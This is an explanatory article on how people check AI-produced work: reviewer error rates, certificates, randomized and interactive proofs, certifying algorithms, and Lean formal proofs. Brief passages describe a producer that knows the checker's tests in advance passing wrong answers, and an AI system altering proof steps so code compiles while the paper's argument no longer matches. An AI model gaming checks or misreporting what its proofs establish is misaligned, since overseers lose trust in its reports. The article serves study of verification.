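# Verifying or Accepting AI Output: How to Check Work the Checker Did Not Produce

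## What is the difference between verifying an output and accepting it?

Verifying an output means gathering evidence about whether it is correct, by examining or testing it. Accepting an output means deciding to rely on it. People often do both at once, but either can happen without the other. People who receive proofs, programs, plans and arguments from AI systems have to decide whether to rely on them. Usually they did not do the work and do not want to redo it. Auditors, journal referees and building inspectors have long been in the same position with other people's work.

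Suppose the payroll officer of a firm with 300 employees asks an AI system for a program that works out overtime pay from weekly timesheets. She specifies that hours above 40 in a week earn one and a half times the normal rate. A few minutes later she has 500 lines of code, and payday is Friday. She can read a little code, but not 500 lines with any confidence.

In this case, the AI system is the producer, though a producer can also be a person. The payroll officer is the checker, a role that another program or a second AI model could also fill. Her one-sentence instruction is the specification, which states what the output is supposed to be or do. Specifications range from loose instructions like hers to statements as exact as a theorem in a formal language.

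She could verify the program by running it on last month's timesheets, for which she already knows the right pay. She could test it on awkward cases, such as an employee with exactly 40 hours. Or she could ask a colleague to read only the lines that do the arithmetic. Each check gives her only some of the evidence, so "verified" does not mean "shown to be correct", and a listener learns little from the word without also hearing how she checked.

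*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), which develops a scale for measuring how critically people use AI, defines verification more broadly, as whatever users do to assess the accuracy, credibility and source quality of AI-generated content. It helps to exclude the producer's reputation from what counts as verification. If the same AI system wrote ten earlier programs that worked, the payroll officer has a reason to accept the eleventh, perhaps a good one, but that reason doesn't come from examining the eleventh program.

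Reproduction means doing the work a second time and comparing the results. She could hire a programmer to write the same program from the same instruction and then run both. If the results disagree, at least one is wrong, but she doesn't yet know which. If they agree, that should reassure her only to the extent that the two producers would have made different mistakes. Getting the same answer from one AI system five times is therefore weak evidence. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that when training has consistently built an error into a model, every sample repeats it. Reproduction overlaps a little with verification, since working out one employee's pay by hand and comparing it with the program's figure reproduces a tiny part of the work. Reproducing all of it can take as much work as the original job, and checkers usually verify to avoid that work.

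### Four combinations

An output can be verified or not, and accepted or not, and all four combinations occur.

The payroll officer might run the program on last month's timesheets, find that every figure matches, and use it on Friday. She has then both verified the program and accepted it. If 12 of the 300 figures are wrong and she sends the program back, she has verified it but not accepted it. She can also reject a program that passed every test, for example because nobody at the firm could repair it if the overtime rules changed.

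With payday a few hours away, she might accept it without verifying it and run it. This is common enough. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites an earlier study in which beginners accepted generated code without validating it. Skipping verification is not always a mistake. Few people would test a script that renames holiday photographs if they had kept copies.

*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, includes an example of the last combination, output rejected without verification. A partner in a legal practice refused to rely on AI for up-to-date law without a verifiable practice for keeping it up to date. The partner did not need to find an error in any particular answer. Other participants checked factual questions against a search engine or primary documents before using the AI's output. The study's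 term for such routines is "release work", because they determine whether an output may leave the desk.

Whether to accept an output depends on the evidence that it is correct and on what happens if it is wrong. The same test results might be enough to justify using the program for a rough budget forecast but not for paying 300 people. Acceptance can also be partial. The payroll officer could run the new program alongside the old method for a month and pay from the old one, which limits the damage from an error and gathers more evidence.

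### Two questions inside "is it correct?"

Suppose the program passes every test she thinks of. In its second week of use, an employee takes one paid holiday of eight hours and works nine hours on each of the other four days. The timesheet shows 44 hours, and the program pays four of them at the overtime rate. Company policy counts only hours worked toward overtime, and the employee worked 36, so none should have been paid at that rate.

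The program followed the instruction, which used the word "hours" without specifying whether holidays count. "Is it correct?" combines two questions, whether the output meets the specification and whether the specification says what the person wanted. Here the answers are yes and no, but they can also be no and yes. A program that left out holidays without being told to might fail a strict comparison with the instruction and still pay everyone properly.

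Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, make much the same distinction for research results. They separate the claim an author makes, the artefact a tool runs (such as a formal theorem or a statistical script), and the verdict the tool returns. A good tool makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable, but it does not ensure that the artefact expresses the claim.

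In a worked example, Eigner and colleagues had an AI agent check the claim that the largest value of the function x·e^(−x), for x from zero upwards, is 0.37. The function peaks at x = 1, where its value is 1/e, or 0.36788 to five places. The claim is false if "0.37" means exactly 37/100, but true if it means a figure rounded to two places, because 1/e lies between 0.365 and 0.375. The agent put both readings to three mathematical tools. Two of them, the Wolfram Language and Lean (a proof assistant, which is software that checks each step of a proof written as code), refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. The third, MATLAB, found the value at the peak but could not establish that it was the maximum, so it returned no decision on either reading.

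Further computation would not determine which reading the author intended. More tools would not help either, since two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree. The example uses two short claims to show how the problem arises, but Eigner and colleagues did not measure how often it arises in practice.

A human programmer might well have asked the payroll officer about holidays before writing any code. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), an interview study of software engineers, one participant said that a weak specification now passes straight into the code because language models do not challenge it the way an experienced engineer would. That is one engineer's experience, and a model can be told to ask questions first. But if the producer does not question the specification, only the checker is left to do so.

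### What a check is worth

A checker can err by passing a wrong output (false acceptance) or by rejecting a correct one (false rejection). Whether an output is wrong depends on the standard, so a test of checkers that scores outputs against a specification will not detect errors in the specification itself.

How much a check helps depends on how often it rejects right outputs and how often it passes wrong ones, and the benefit can be surprisingly small. In an invented example, two reviewers each check the same 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right. Both pass 95% of the right outputs, but Reviewer A passes 40% of the wrong ones and Reviewer B passes 85%.

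| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 900 | 855 | 855 | 900 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 100 | 40 | 85 | 100 |
| Total accepted | 895 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are right | 95.5% | 91.0% | 90.0% |

Reviewer B checked 1,000 outputs and rejected 60, of which 45 were right and 15 were wrong. This raised the share of right outputs among those accepted by one percentage point. However, B's verdicts were correct only 870 times, while someone who accepted every output would have been correct 900 times.

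In general, a check multiplies the odds that an output is right by the pass rate for right outputs divided by the pass rate for wrong ones. Before any check, there are nine right outputs for every wrong one. A's multiplier is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, so A accepts roughly 21 right outputs for each wrong one. B's is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1, so B accepts roughly 10. A reviewer who passed 95% of all outputs, right or wrong, would have a multiplier of 1 and leave the odds unchanged, but would still discard 45 right outputs.

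A reviewer's false acceptance rate is easy to confuse with the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. A's false acceptance rate is 40%, meaning that A accepts 40 of the 100 wrong outputs. Only 4.5% of the outputs A accepts are wrong, because few outputs were wrong to begin with. This share depends on the producer as much as on the reviewer. If a better producer gets 980 of 1,000 outputs right, over 99% of the outputs A accepts are right, but A rejects 61 outputs, 49 of which are also right.

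The approval rate is often the only number an institution records, and it does not show any of this. B approves 94% of outputs, but so would a perfect reviewer whose producer got 940 out of 1,000 right. To tell the two apart, somebody has to find out which outputs were wrong without relying on the reviewer's verdict.

### Why the question has become pressing

For most of history, producing a piece of work took longer than reading it, so a reviewer could more or less keep up. With AI, reviewing often takes longer. One engineer in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* estimated that reviewing an implementation the AI writes in one go takes three to four times as long as generating it.

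The best measurements come from software firms. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used activity records from 718 firms to compare those that had adopted AI coding agents with those that had not yet. After adoption, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests (bundles of changes that a programmer submits for review) by 23%, but finished work showed no statistically significant rise. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The comparison assumes that the timing of adoption was unrelated to how fast a firm would have grown anyway, which is plausible but hard to prove.

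A November revision, with data to August 2026, has larger numbers. The software writer Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that code is up 44% and pull requests 35.7%, while completed tasks are up 13.7%, a result of borderline statistical significance. The time from submission to approval has grown by 56.1%. Of these firms, 79.1% have adopted AI review tools, but people still do most of the reviewing.

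Using AI to review code may not help developers keep up with reviews. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at one large software company and received 2,590 responses. Developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who did not. This is a correlation, and developers with the longest queues may have been more likely to start using AI review. The study also found that human reviewers were shifting their attention towards design and intent, including whether the code is what people wanted.

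In mathematics the change came more suddenly. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large batch of new results from an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used per result at about three hours on its ChatGPT Pro service. Eigner and colleagues count 719 manuscripts in 372 families, more than human referees could read in a reasonable time. About 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean.

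Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that, four days after the release, three proofs had already been withdrawn and another 14 had needed repairs. They describe such repairs as normal for research at the frontier. Even for the results with a complete Lean proof, nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in Lean matched the original problems.

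## When is checking cheaper than doing the work again?

Many outputs take far less effort to check than to produce. Suppose somebody wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1,022,117. Trying the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes 169 divisions before one works, but anyone given the answer 1,009 × 1,013 can confirm it with a single multiplication, without knowing how it was found. Software engineers who judge AI-written code by reading it have no such easy shortcut, and they can spend longer reviewing the code than the AI system spent writing it.

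The difference grows with the length of the number. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in well under a second, but no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer recover them from their product in a lifetime. Similarly, solving a Sudoku may take an hour, but checking a full grid only requires looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box, and confirming that the printed clues are unchanged.

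### Certificates

The statement "1,022,117 is not prime" alone doesn't help a checker confirm it. Adding the factor 1,009 reduces the check to one division. The factor is a certificate, meaning extra information supplied with an answer to make it easy to check.

Computer scientists use certificates to define NP, a class of yes-or-no questions. A question is in NP if every case where the answer is "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and no case where the answer is "no" has one. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of cryptography lecture notes, defines NP this way and calls a certificate a "witness". The certificate must be short enough for the checker to read in the time allowed. "Is there a round trip through these 50 towns of under 2,000 kilometres?"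 is in NP because the trip itself is the certificate. A plan of action can often serve as a certificate too, since a checker can step through it.

A question can be in NP whether its certificates are easy or hard to find. Some questions in NP are easy to answer from scratch. These make up the class P, the questions a computer can answer in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP. If they are right, no fast method can answer some NP questions in general, even though their certificates are quick to check.

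### Claims that nothing exists

The certificate for the claim "some input makes this program fail" is the input itself. For the payroll program, one timesheet with a paid holiday and 44 hours was enough. The opposite claim, that no input makes the program fail, covers every possible input. A program that reads a single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 585 years.

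Claims that no better solution exists have the same difficulty. Fifty towns allow about 3 × 10^62 different round trips, so a list of them all with their lengths would be far too long to serve as a certificate. Questions whose "no" cases have short certificates form the class co-NP. Most theorists believe that NP and co-NP differ, which would mean that some questions have short certificates for "yes" but not for "no". For programs in general the problem is harder still, since no algorithm can decide for every program whether some input makes it fail. A formal proof of correctness certifies that a program has no bugs relative to its specification, but there is no guarantee that a short proof exists or that anyone will find it.

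There are useful exceptions. Imagine a workshop that earns $3 on each chair and $2 on each stool. It can make at most four items a day, of which at most two can be chairs. An AI system proposes two chairs and two stools, for $10. To show that no plan does better, double the first limit and add the second:

- twice the item limit: 2 × chairs + 2 × stools ≤ 8
- the chair limit: chairs ≤ 2
- added together: 3 × chairs + 2 × stools ≤ 10

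The left side of the last line is the workshop's earnings, so no plan can earn more than $10. The certificate consists of the multipliers 2 and 1. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) includes this technique, linear programming duality, among its general methods for building certificates. Anyone who asks an AI system for the best schedule or the cheapest mix can also ask for such a bound. Many problems have no convenient bound, though, and then the checker can only confirm that the solution is valid and has the claimed value.

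### Checking with random numbers

A checker who will accept a tiny chance of error can sometimes do without a certificate. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a test of this sort for the product of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Take these two:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

Each entry of the product AB combines a row of A with a column of B. The bottom-right entry, for example, is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. Suppose a producer returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]], in which only that entry is wrong.

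Freivalds' test picks a random vector r, here a pair of numbers that are each 0 or 1. The checker multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. At no point does the checker compute AB. There are four possible vectors:

| r | B times r | A times that | C times r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | C passes |
| (1,0) | (5,7) | (19,43) | (19,43) | C passes |
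| (0,1) | (6,8) | (22,50) | (22,51) | Error exposed |
| (1,1) | (11,15) | (41,93) | (41,94) | Error exposed |

The vector (1,0) misses the error because it selects only the first column of C, which is correct. The vector (0,1) reveals the error because it selects the second column.

A wrong product of any size passes one such test with probability at most one half. If C is wrong, the difference D between C and the true product has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. C passes only if D times r is zero in every row. In row i, that result equals d times the j-th number in r, plus a remainder that depends only on the other numbers in r. Whatever those other numbers are, changing the j-th number from 0 to 1 changes the result by d, so at most one of the two choices gives zero. The checker picks each with probability one half.

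Twenty independent tests pass a wrong product with probability at most 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576, and never reject a correct one. For matrices as small as these, the test saves no work. But multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the school method takes a billion multiplications, while twenty tests take about 60 million.

The producer must not have the vectors in advance. If it were given the information that the checker would use only (1,0), it could fill the second column with wrong numbers and still pass. The guarantee also depends on matrix algebra, which ensures that even one wrong entry changes the result for at least half of all vectors. Running a program on random inputs gives no such guarantee, because a bug may affect only one input in a billion.

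### Questioning a powerful producer

In the mid-1980s Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff went further and let the checker ask questions. In their interactive proofs, a producer (the "prover") with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker (the "verifier") with limited time that a statement is true. The MIT notes give two requirements. Completeness means that if the statement is true, an honest producer can get the checker to accept with probability at least 2/3. Soundness means that if it is false, no producer can get the checker to accept with probability above 1/3. Repeating the conversation makes both false rejection and false acceptance as rare as the checker wants.

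The checker's questions have to be unpredictable. *iSMC* (2026), which describes a tool for verifying system designs, notes that interaction adds power only when the checker makes random choices. If the producer could predict the questions, it could write out the whole conversation beforehand and hand it over as an ordinary certificate.

The sum-check protocol lets a checker verify a huge sum by questioning whoever computed it instead of redoing the addition. The sum starts from a polynomial (an expression that combines variables by addition and multiplication) and adds up its values for every way of setting the variables to 0 or 1. With 30 variables, there are more than a billion values. The checker can evaluate the polynomial at one point but cannot add up that many values.

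This example adapts one in the MIT notes. The polynomial is x + y, and all arithmetic is modulo 7, so only remainders after division by 7 count. The four values are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the true total is 4. Suppose the producer claims it is 5.

1. The checker asks the producer to add up over y only, leaving x as a variable. The honest reply is 2x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4. To support the false claim, the producer sends x + 2 instead, whose values 2 and 3 add up to 5.
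2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 5. The producer's expression gives 7, which is 0 modulo 7. The producer now has to defend a new claim, that the values of 5 + y at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 0. (They really add up to 11, which is 4.)
3. The checker asks for the polynomial in y with x fixed at 5. The honest reply, 5 + y, would contradict the new claim. The producer sends 5y + 1, whose values 1 and 6 add up to 7, or 0.
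4. The checker picks a random value for y, say 3. The producer's expression gives 16, which is 2. The checker then works out x + y for x = 5 and y = 3, gets 8, which is 1, and rejects.

A false total forces the producer to send a false polynomial, and two different polynomials agree at only a few points. Here x + 2 and 2x + 1 agree only at x = 1. If the checker had picked 1, the false claim would have become a true one, and the producer could have answered honestly from then on. This has a 1/7 chance of happening in each of the two rounds, so the producer succeeds with probability at most 2/7.

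In general the probability is at most m × d / q, where m is the number of variables, d is the highest power of any variable, and q is the number of values the checker picks from. With 30 variables, d = 1 and q near 2^128, this probability is negligible. The checker does 30 short checks and evaluates the polynomial once.

Adi Shamir used this protocol to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains both NP and co-NP, so it includes claims that no solution exists. For example, a checker can translate a logical formula into a polynomial whose total is the number of ways to make the formula true. The claim that nothing makes the formula true then becomes the claim that the total is 0, which the checker can test with sum-check. The theorem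 shows that a weak checker can reliably judge claims for which nobody knows a short certificate, even if the producer is far more capable and wants to deceive.

The theorem has limits for checking AI output. It covers only exact mathematical claims, and nobody knows how to turn "this is a sound hiring policy" into a polynomial. In Shamir's protocol, the producer's work may also grow exponentially even when the original calculation was fast, although Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum later found a protocol that avoids this for calculations that split into many parallel parts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes a checker who carries out every step exactly. People, however, get tired and skip steps. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing answers before a less capable judge, borrows from this theory but usually has a fallible judge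 too.

### Programs whose answers come with evidence

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan applied similar ideas to ordinary software. They wanted to check a program's answer on one particular input by using the program itself, without trusting it. Suppose a program decides whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points, and it answers that networks G and H are different. The checker secretly picks G or H at random, shuffles the names, and asks the program whether the shuffled network matches G. If G and H are different, a correct program always gets this right. If they are the same, the shuffled network doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the program's reply fits its earlier answer only half the time. After twenty rounds, the chance of failing to catch a wrong answer of "different" is about one in a million.

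McConnell and colleagues point out that Blum and Kannan mainly checked programs in their standard form. A certifying algorithm instead supplies a certificate with every answer. One of their examples amounts to seating guests at two tables so that no two enemies sit together. If it is possible, the seating plan is the certificate. If it is impossible, the algorithm returns a short certificate in the form of an odd-length ring of enemies, such as Ann and Ben, Ben and Cat, and Cat and Ann. Neighbors in the ring must sit at different tables, which is impossible with an odd number of people.

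The user has to understand why a ring of enemies rules out a seating plan, but does not have to understand the algorithm or know that such a ring always exists when seating fails. McConnell and colleagues count more than 100 certifying algorithms. Two of them, Mehlhorn and Näher, came to favour the approach after a bug in their own software library's test for whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. The user rejects any answer whose certificate fails, even though the answer may still be right.

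In George Necula's proof-carrying code, from the 1990s, the producer of a program supplies it with a formal proof that it obeys a safety policy the recipient has set, such as never reading memory outside a given area. The recipient's computer works out from the code what needs proving, then runs a small proof checker on the supplied proof. If someone alters the code on the way, either the proof no longer fits or the altered code is still safe. The recipient does not have to trust the producer, but learns only that the code obeys the policy, so a payroll program with a valid proof of memory safety could still pay overtime for holidays by mistake.

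Cryptographers have turned interactive proofs into short written proofs that a given program, such as an AI model, produced a given output from a given input. A customer who pays for a large model could use such a proof to check that the provider did not run a cheaper one, as long as nobody can break the underlying cryptography. But the proof does not show that the output is true. If the model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the proof confirms only that the model gave this answer.

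### Training models to prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then convince a hand-written checking program that the answer is right. The checker is sound for every input and against every model, meaning that it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. The model's success is only an average, the share β of typical inputs on which it both answers and convinces the checker. The model is therefore right on at least a share β − s of typical inputs.

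They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and the numbers −3 and 7 certify it, because −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left side, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger. The checker checks that the equation holds and that 21 divides both 1,071 and 462. It never accepts a wrong answer, so s is 0.

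Amit and colleagues trained small language models (6.3 million parameters) on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. The last column below shows right answers minus proved answers.

| Training | Right answers | Right and proved | Right but not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
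| Answers with proofs and working | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

A user who accepted only proved answers would never accept a wrong one, but with the model in the second row they would reject almost two in five right answers. Reinforcement learning, which here meant generating proofs and adjusting the model whenever the checker accepted one, helped but was slow. Showing the model some intermediate steps of Euclid's method, the standard way to find the divisor, helped much more. Models trained this way also proved some answers that needed more steps than the training examples showed.

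The experiment demonstrates the method on a problem that a pocket calculator can solve. Each new kind of question needs its own checker and, with the methods Amit and colleagues used, its own trained model. Where nobody can write the checker by hand, researchers have tried training one, as in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). A trained checker can handle less exact questions, but its design does not guarantee soundness, so researchers have to estimate it or argue for it.

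*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) distinguishes being correct from being checkable. A model that is sometimes wrong is still checkable if it can convince the checker whenever it is right and no argument can get a wrong answer accepted. The paper proposes keeping the solving model fixed and training a second model to justify its answer, so that requiring a checkable proof does not change the answer.

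### Do language models judge better than they generate?

The checkers discussed so far follow exact rules. A language model can also judge whether an answer is right, and AI judges are useful partly because models are often better at judging an answer than at producing it. The difference between these two abilities is called the generation-verification gap.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found an extreme case of checking being easier than producing. They trained a billion-parameter model to compare two proposed tours of a network, only one of which was valid, meaning that it followed existing links, visited every point once and returned to the start. On new networks, the model preferred the valid tour 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked to produce valid tours itself, it never succeeded.

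Their mathematical explanation is that the model's verdict depends on how much training has raised the probability of a tour relative to its starting value. If the model initially produces a valid tour once in a trillion attempts, training might raise that rate a hundredfold. That increase is enough to tell valid tours from invalid ones, but the model would still produce a valid tour only once in ten billion attempts. A dozen lines of ordinary code would check a tour without errors, so a model's judgement is more useful for tasks where nobody can write such code.

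Checking can be easier than answering for factual questions. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) study this gap in factual recall, which they distinguish from gaps in computation and in matters of taste. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it, and for a while they judged statements well above chance but produced almost no right answers. Further training on unrelated facts then damaged production more than recognition.

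To test commercial models, Davidson and colleagues used S&P 500 closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They asked for each fact openly, then asked the model to judge a true version and a slightly altered one. Averaged over the three subjects, the largest models scored as follows at low reasoning effort:

| | GPT 5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Produced the right answer | 0.45 | 0.65 |
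| Judged correctly, on average | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Accepted true statements | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Rejected false statements | 0.64 | 0.83 |

The raw gaps are 0.28 and 0.18, but guessing inflates them, because it gets half of the judgements right and almost none of the open questions. A model that knew 45% of the facts and guessed at random on the rest would score 0.45 + 0.55/2, or about 0.73, as a judge. A model that knew 65% would score about 0.83. These match the measured scores, so the averages alone are not evidence that either model recognises facts it cannot produce.

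Some narrow results suggest that a model can check answers it could not produce. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. That averages 84%, well above the 75% it would get by recalling half the scores and guessing on the rest. Davidson and colleagues imagine two friends who disagree about a score, one of whom is right. If the model judges each claim separately and its errors are independent, it accepts only the right claim 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither, so the friends at least know to look the score up.

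The models can both produce and recognise recent share prices, which many sources report, but can do neither for old lottery numbers, so the gap between the two abilities closes in both cases. More reasoning did little to change this, and it made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept both true and false statements.

Checking is sometimes harder than doing the work. Writing one correct sorting program is a beginner's exercise, but no method can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly. Davidson and colleagues also found that checking can be harder in factual recall. When they changed one of their invented facts and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer to an open question, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked whether each was right. The commercial models showed a weaker form of the same error with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting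 a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. A model used to check a price, a regulation or the name of an office-holder from memory is therefore likely to accept some answers that used to be right.

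## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

A formal proof is a certificate for a mathematical claim. A small, fixed program checks every step, so checking the proof takes no judgement from a person or a language model. If the program accepts the proof, and the proof does not exploit a bug in the program, the theorem follows from the axioms. People still have to check whether that theorem is the one they care about, and several disputes over AI-written proofs in 2026 have depended on this question.

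### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem double_even (n : ℕ) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

The part before `:=` is the formal statement, which reads "for every natural number n, there is a k such that n + n = 2k". The part after it is the proof. It uses n as k, then calls a small program named `omega` to prove that n + n = 2n. Lean expands the result into a term that spells out every inference and passes the term to the kernel, which checks each inference against fixed rules. It therefore doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. The kernel rejects the term if the proof contains a mistake, whether `omega` made it or an AI system that wrote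 the whole line did.

Most Lean proofs rest on at most three standard axioms. One is a form of the axiom of choice, and the other two concern when Lean may treat two statements or two objects as equal. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that any theorem depends on. It also shows whether the proof relies on `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an author compile an unfinished proof.

A proof's list of axioms can show what else it depends on. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a very short "proof" that Lean accepted. Its list had a fourth axiom in addition to Lean's three standard ones. The extra axiom came from `native_decide`, a shortcut that runs compiled code and accepts the result without checking it, so the proof also depends on the compiler having no bugs.

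Most authors build on Mathlib rather than starting from the axioms. Mathlib is a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Anyone who states a theorem in Mathlib's terms uses definitions that many other people have already read and used.

Formal proofs used to take years of human work. Hales puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, at 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

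### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposed four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove that statement?
- Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

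To show how a statement can go wrong, Buzzard gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement appears to mean that no cube is the sum of two cubes, no fourth power is the sum of two fourth powers, and so on, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because Lean checks only that a statement is well formed, not that it is true. No proof of it will compile, though, so anyone who tried to prove it would soon discover the mistake.

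A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because a proof then exists. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built such a mistake into a formal version of Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Karazoupis used this subtraction in place of an exact equation, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upwards. For 20, the statement requires only that 6 − 20 equal 0, which is true in Lean. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true, but it is not Goldbach's conjecture.

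A Lean expert can catch either mistake in a minute when the statement is one line long. Some statements are far longer because they need definitions that Mathlib lacks. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

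He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described one of the groups wrongly, the list would probably be missing a real group, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. This reasoning applies to mistakes that make a statement false, as in the Fermat example, but not to mistakes that make it easier to prove, such as a definition of "simple" that covers too few groups.

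Sometimes the Lean code doesn't cover a paper's main result. OpenAI's October 2026 release included 290 theorems with Lean code, and Buzzard counts around 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who sees "with Lean proof" beside a title could easily assume it does. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the written and formal versions differ in subtle or significant ways. Still, the three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code.

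The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI released a Lean proof of one counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that a space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere must also be smooth in the same way, so one counterexample is enough to disprove it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the six accompanying papers claim more, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

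People overstate their own formal results too. *The Footprint Moved*, by the website Artificial Wasteland, applies Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen sentences on the pages overstated what the files proved.

Even when the statements match, the written argument can be wrong. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof published with it. An AI system may repair or replace a faulty step to get its Lean code to compile. The code then still proves the theorem, and Avigad and colleagues see little doubt that the Navier–Stokes theorem is correct. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper cannot rely on the Lean check for that step.

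### Does the code compile, and does it prove that statement?

Compiling a proof is simple in principle but can take a lot of memory. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory while compiling it, and he declined to comment on the proof until he had compiled it. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also advises compiling such code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because compiling a Lean file can run programs contained in the file, which could in theory delete the user's files.

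Lean code that compiles may still prove something other than what it seems to prove. Lean lets authors introduce their own notation and definitions. A familiar-looking line near the end of a long file may therefore mean something unusual because of a line near the beginning, and nobody can rule this out by skimming 13 million lines.

The remedy is to put the theorem alone in a separate "challenge file", with `sorry` in place of the proof and imports only from libraries that people trust. A tool named Comparator then checks that the theorem in the AI system's code is the same, including the definitions it depends on, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) argued that challenge files are useful even without the tool, because they specify what counts as success. A person then has to read only the challenge file, however long the proof is.

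### Does the proof rely on a kernel bug?

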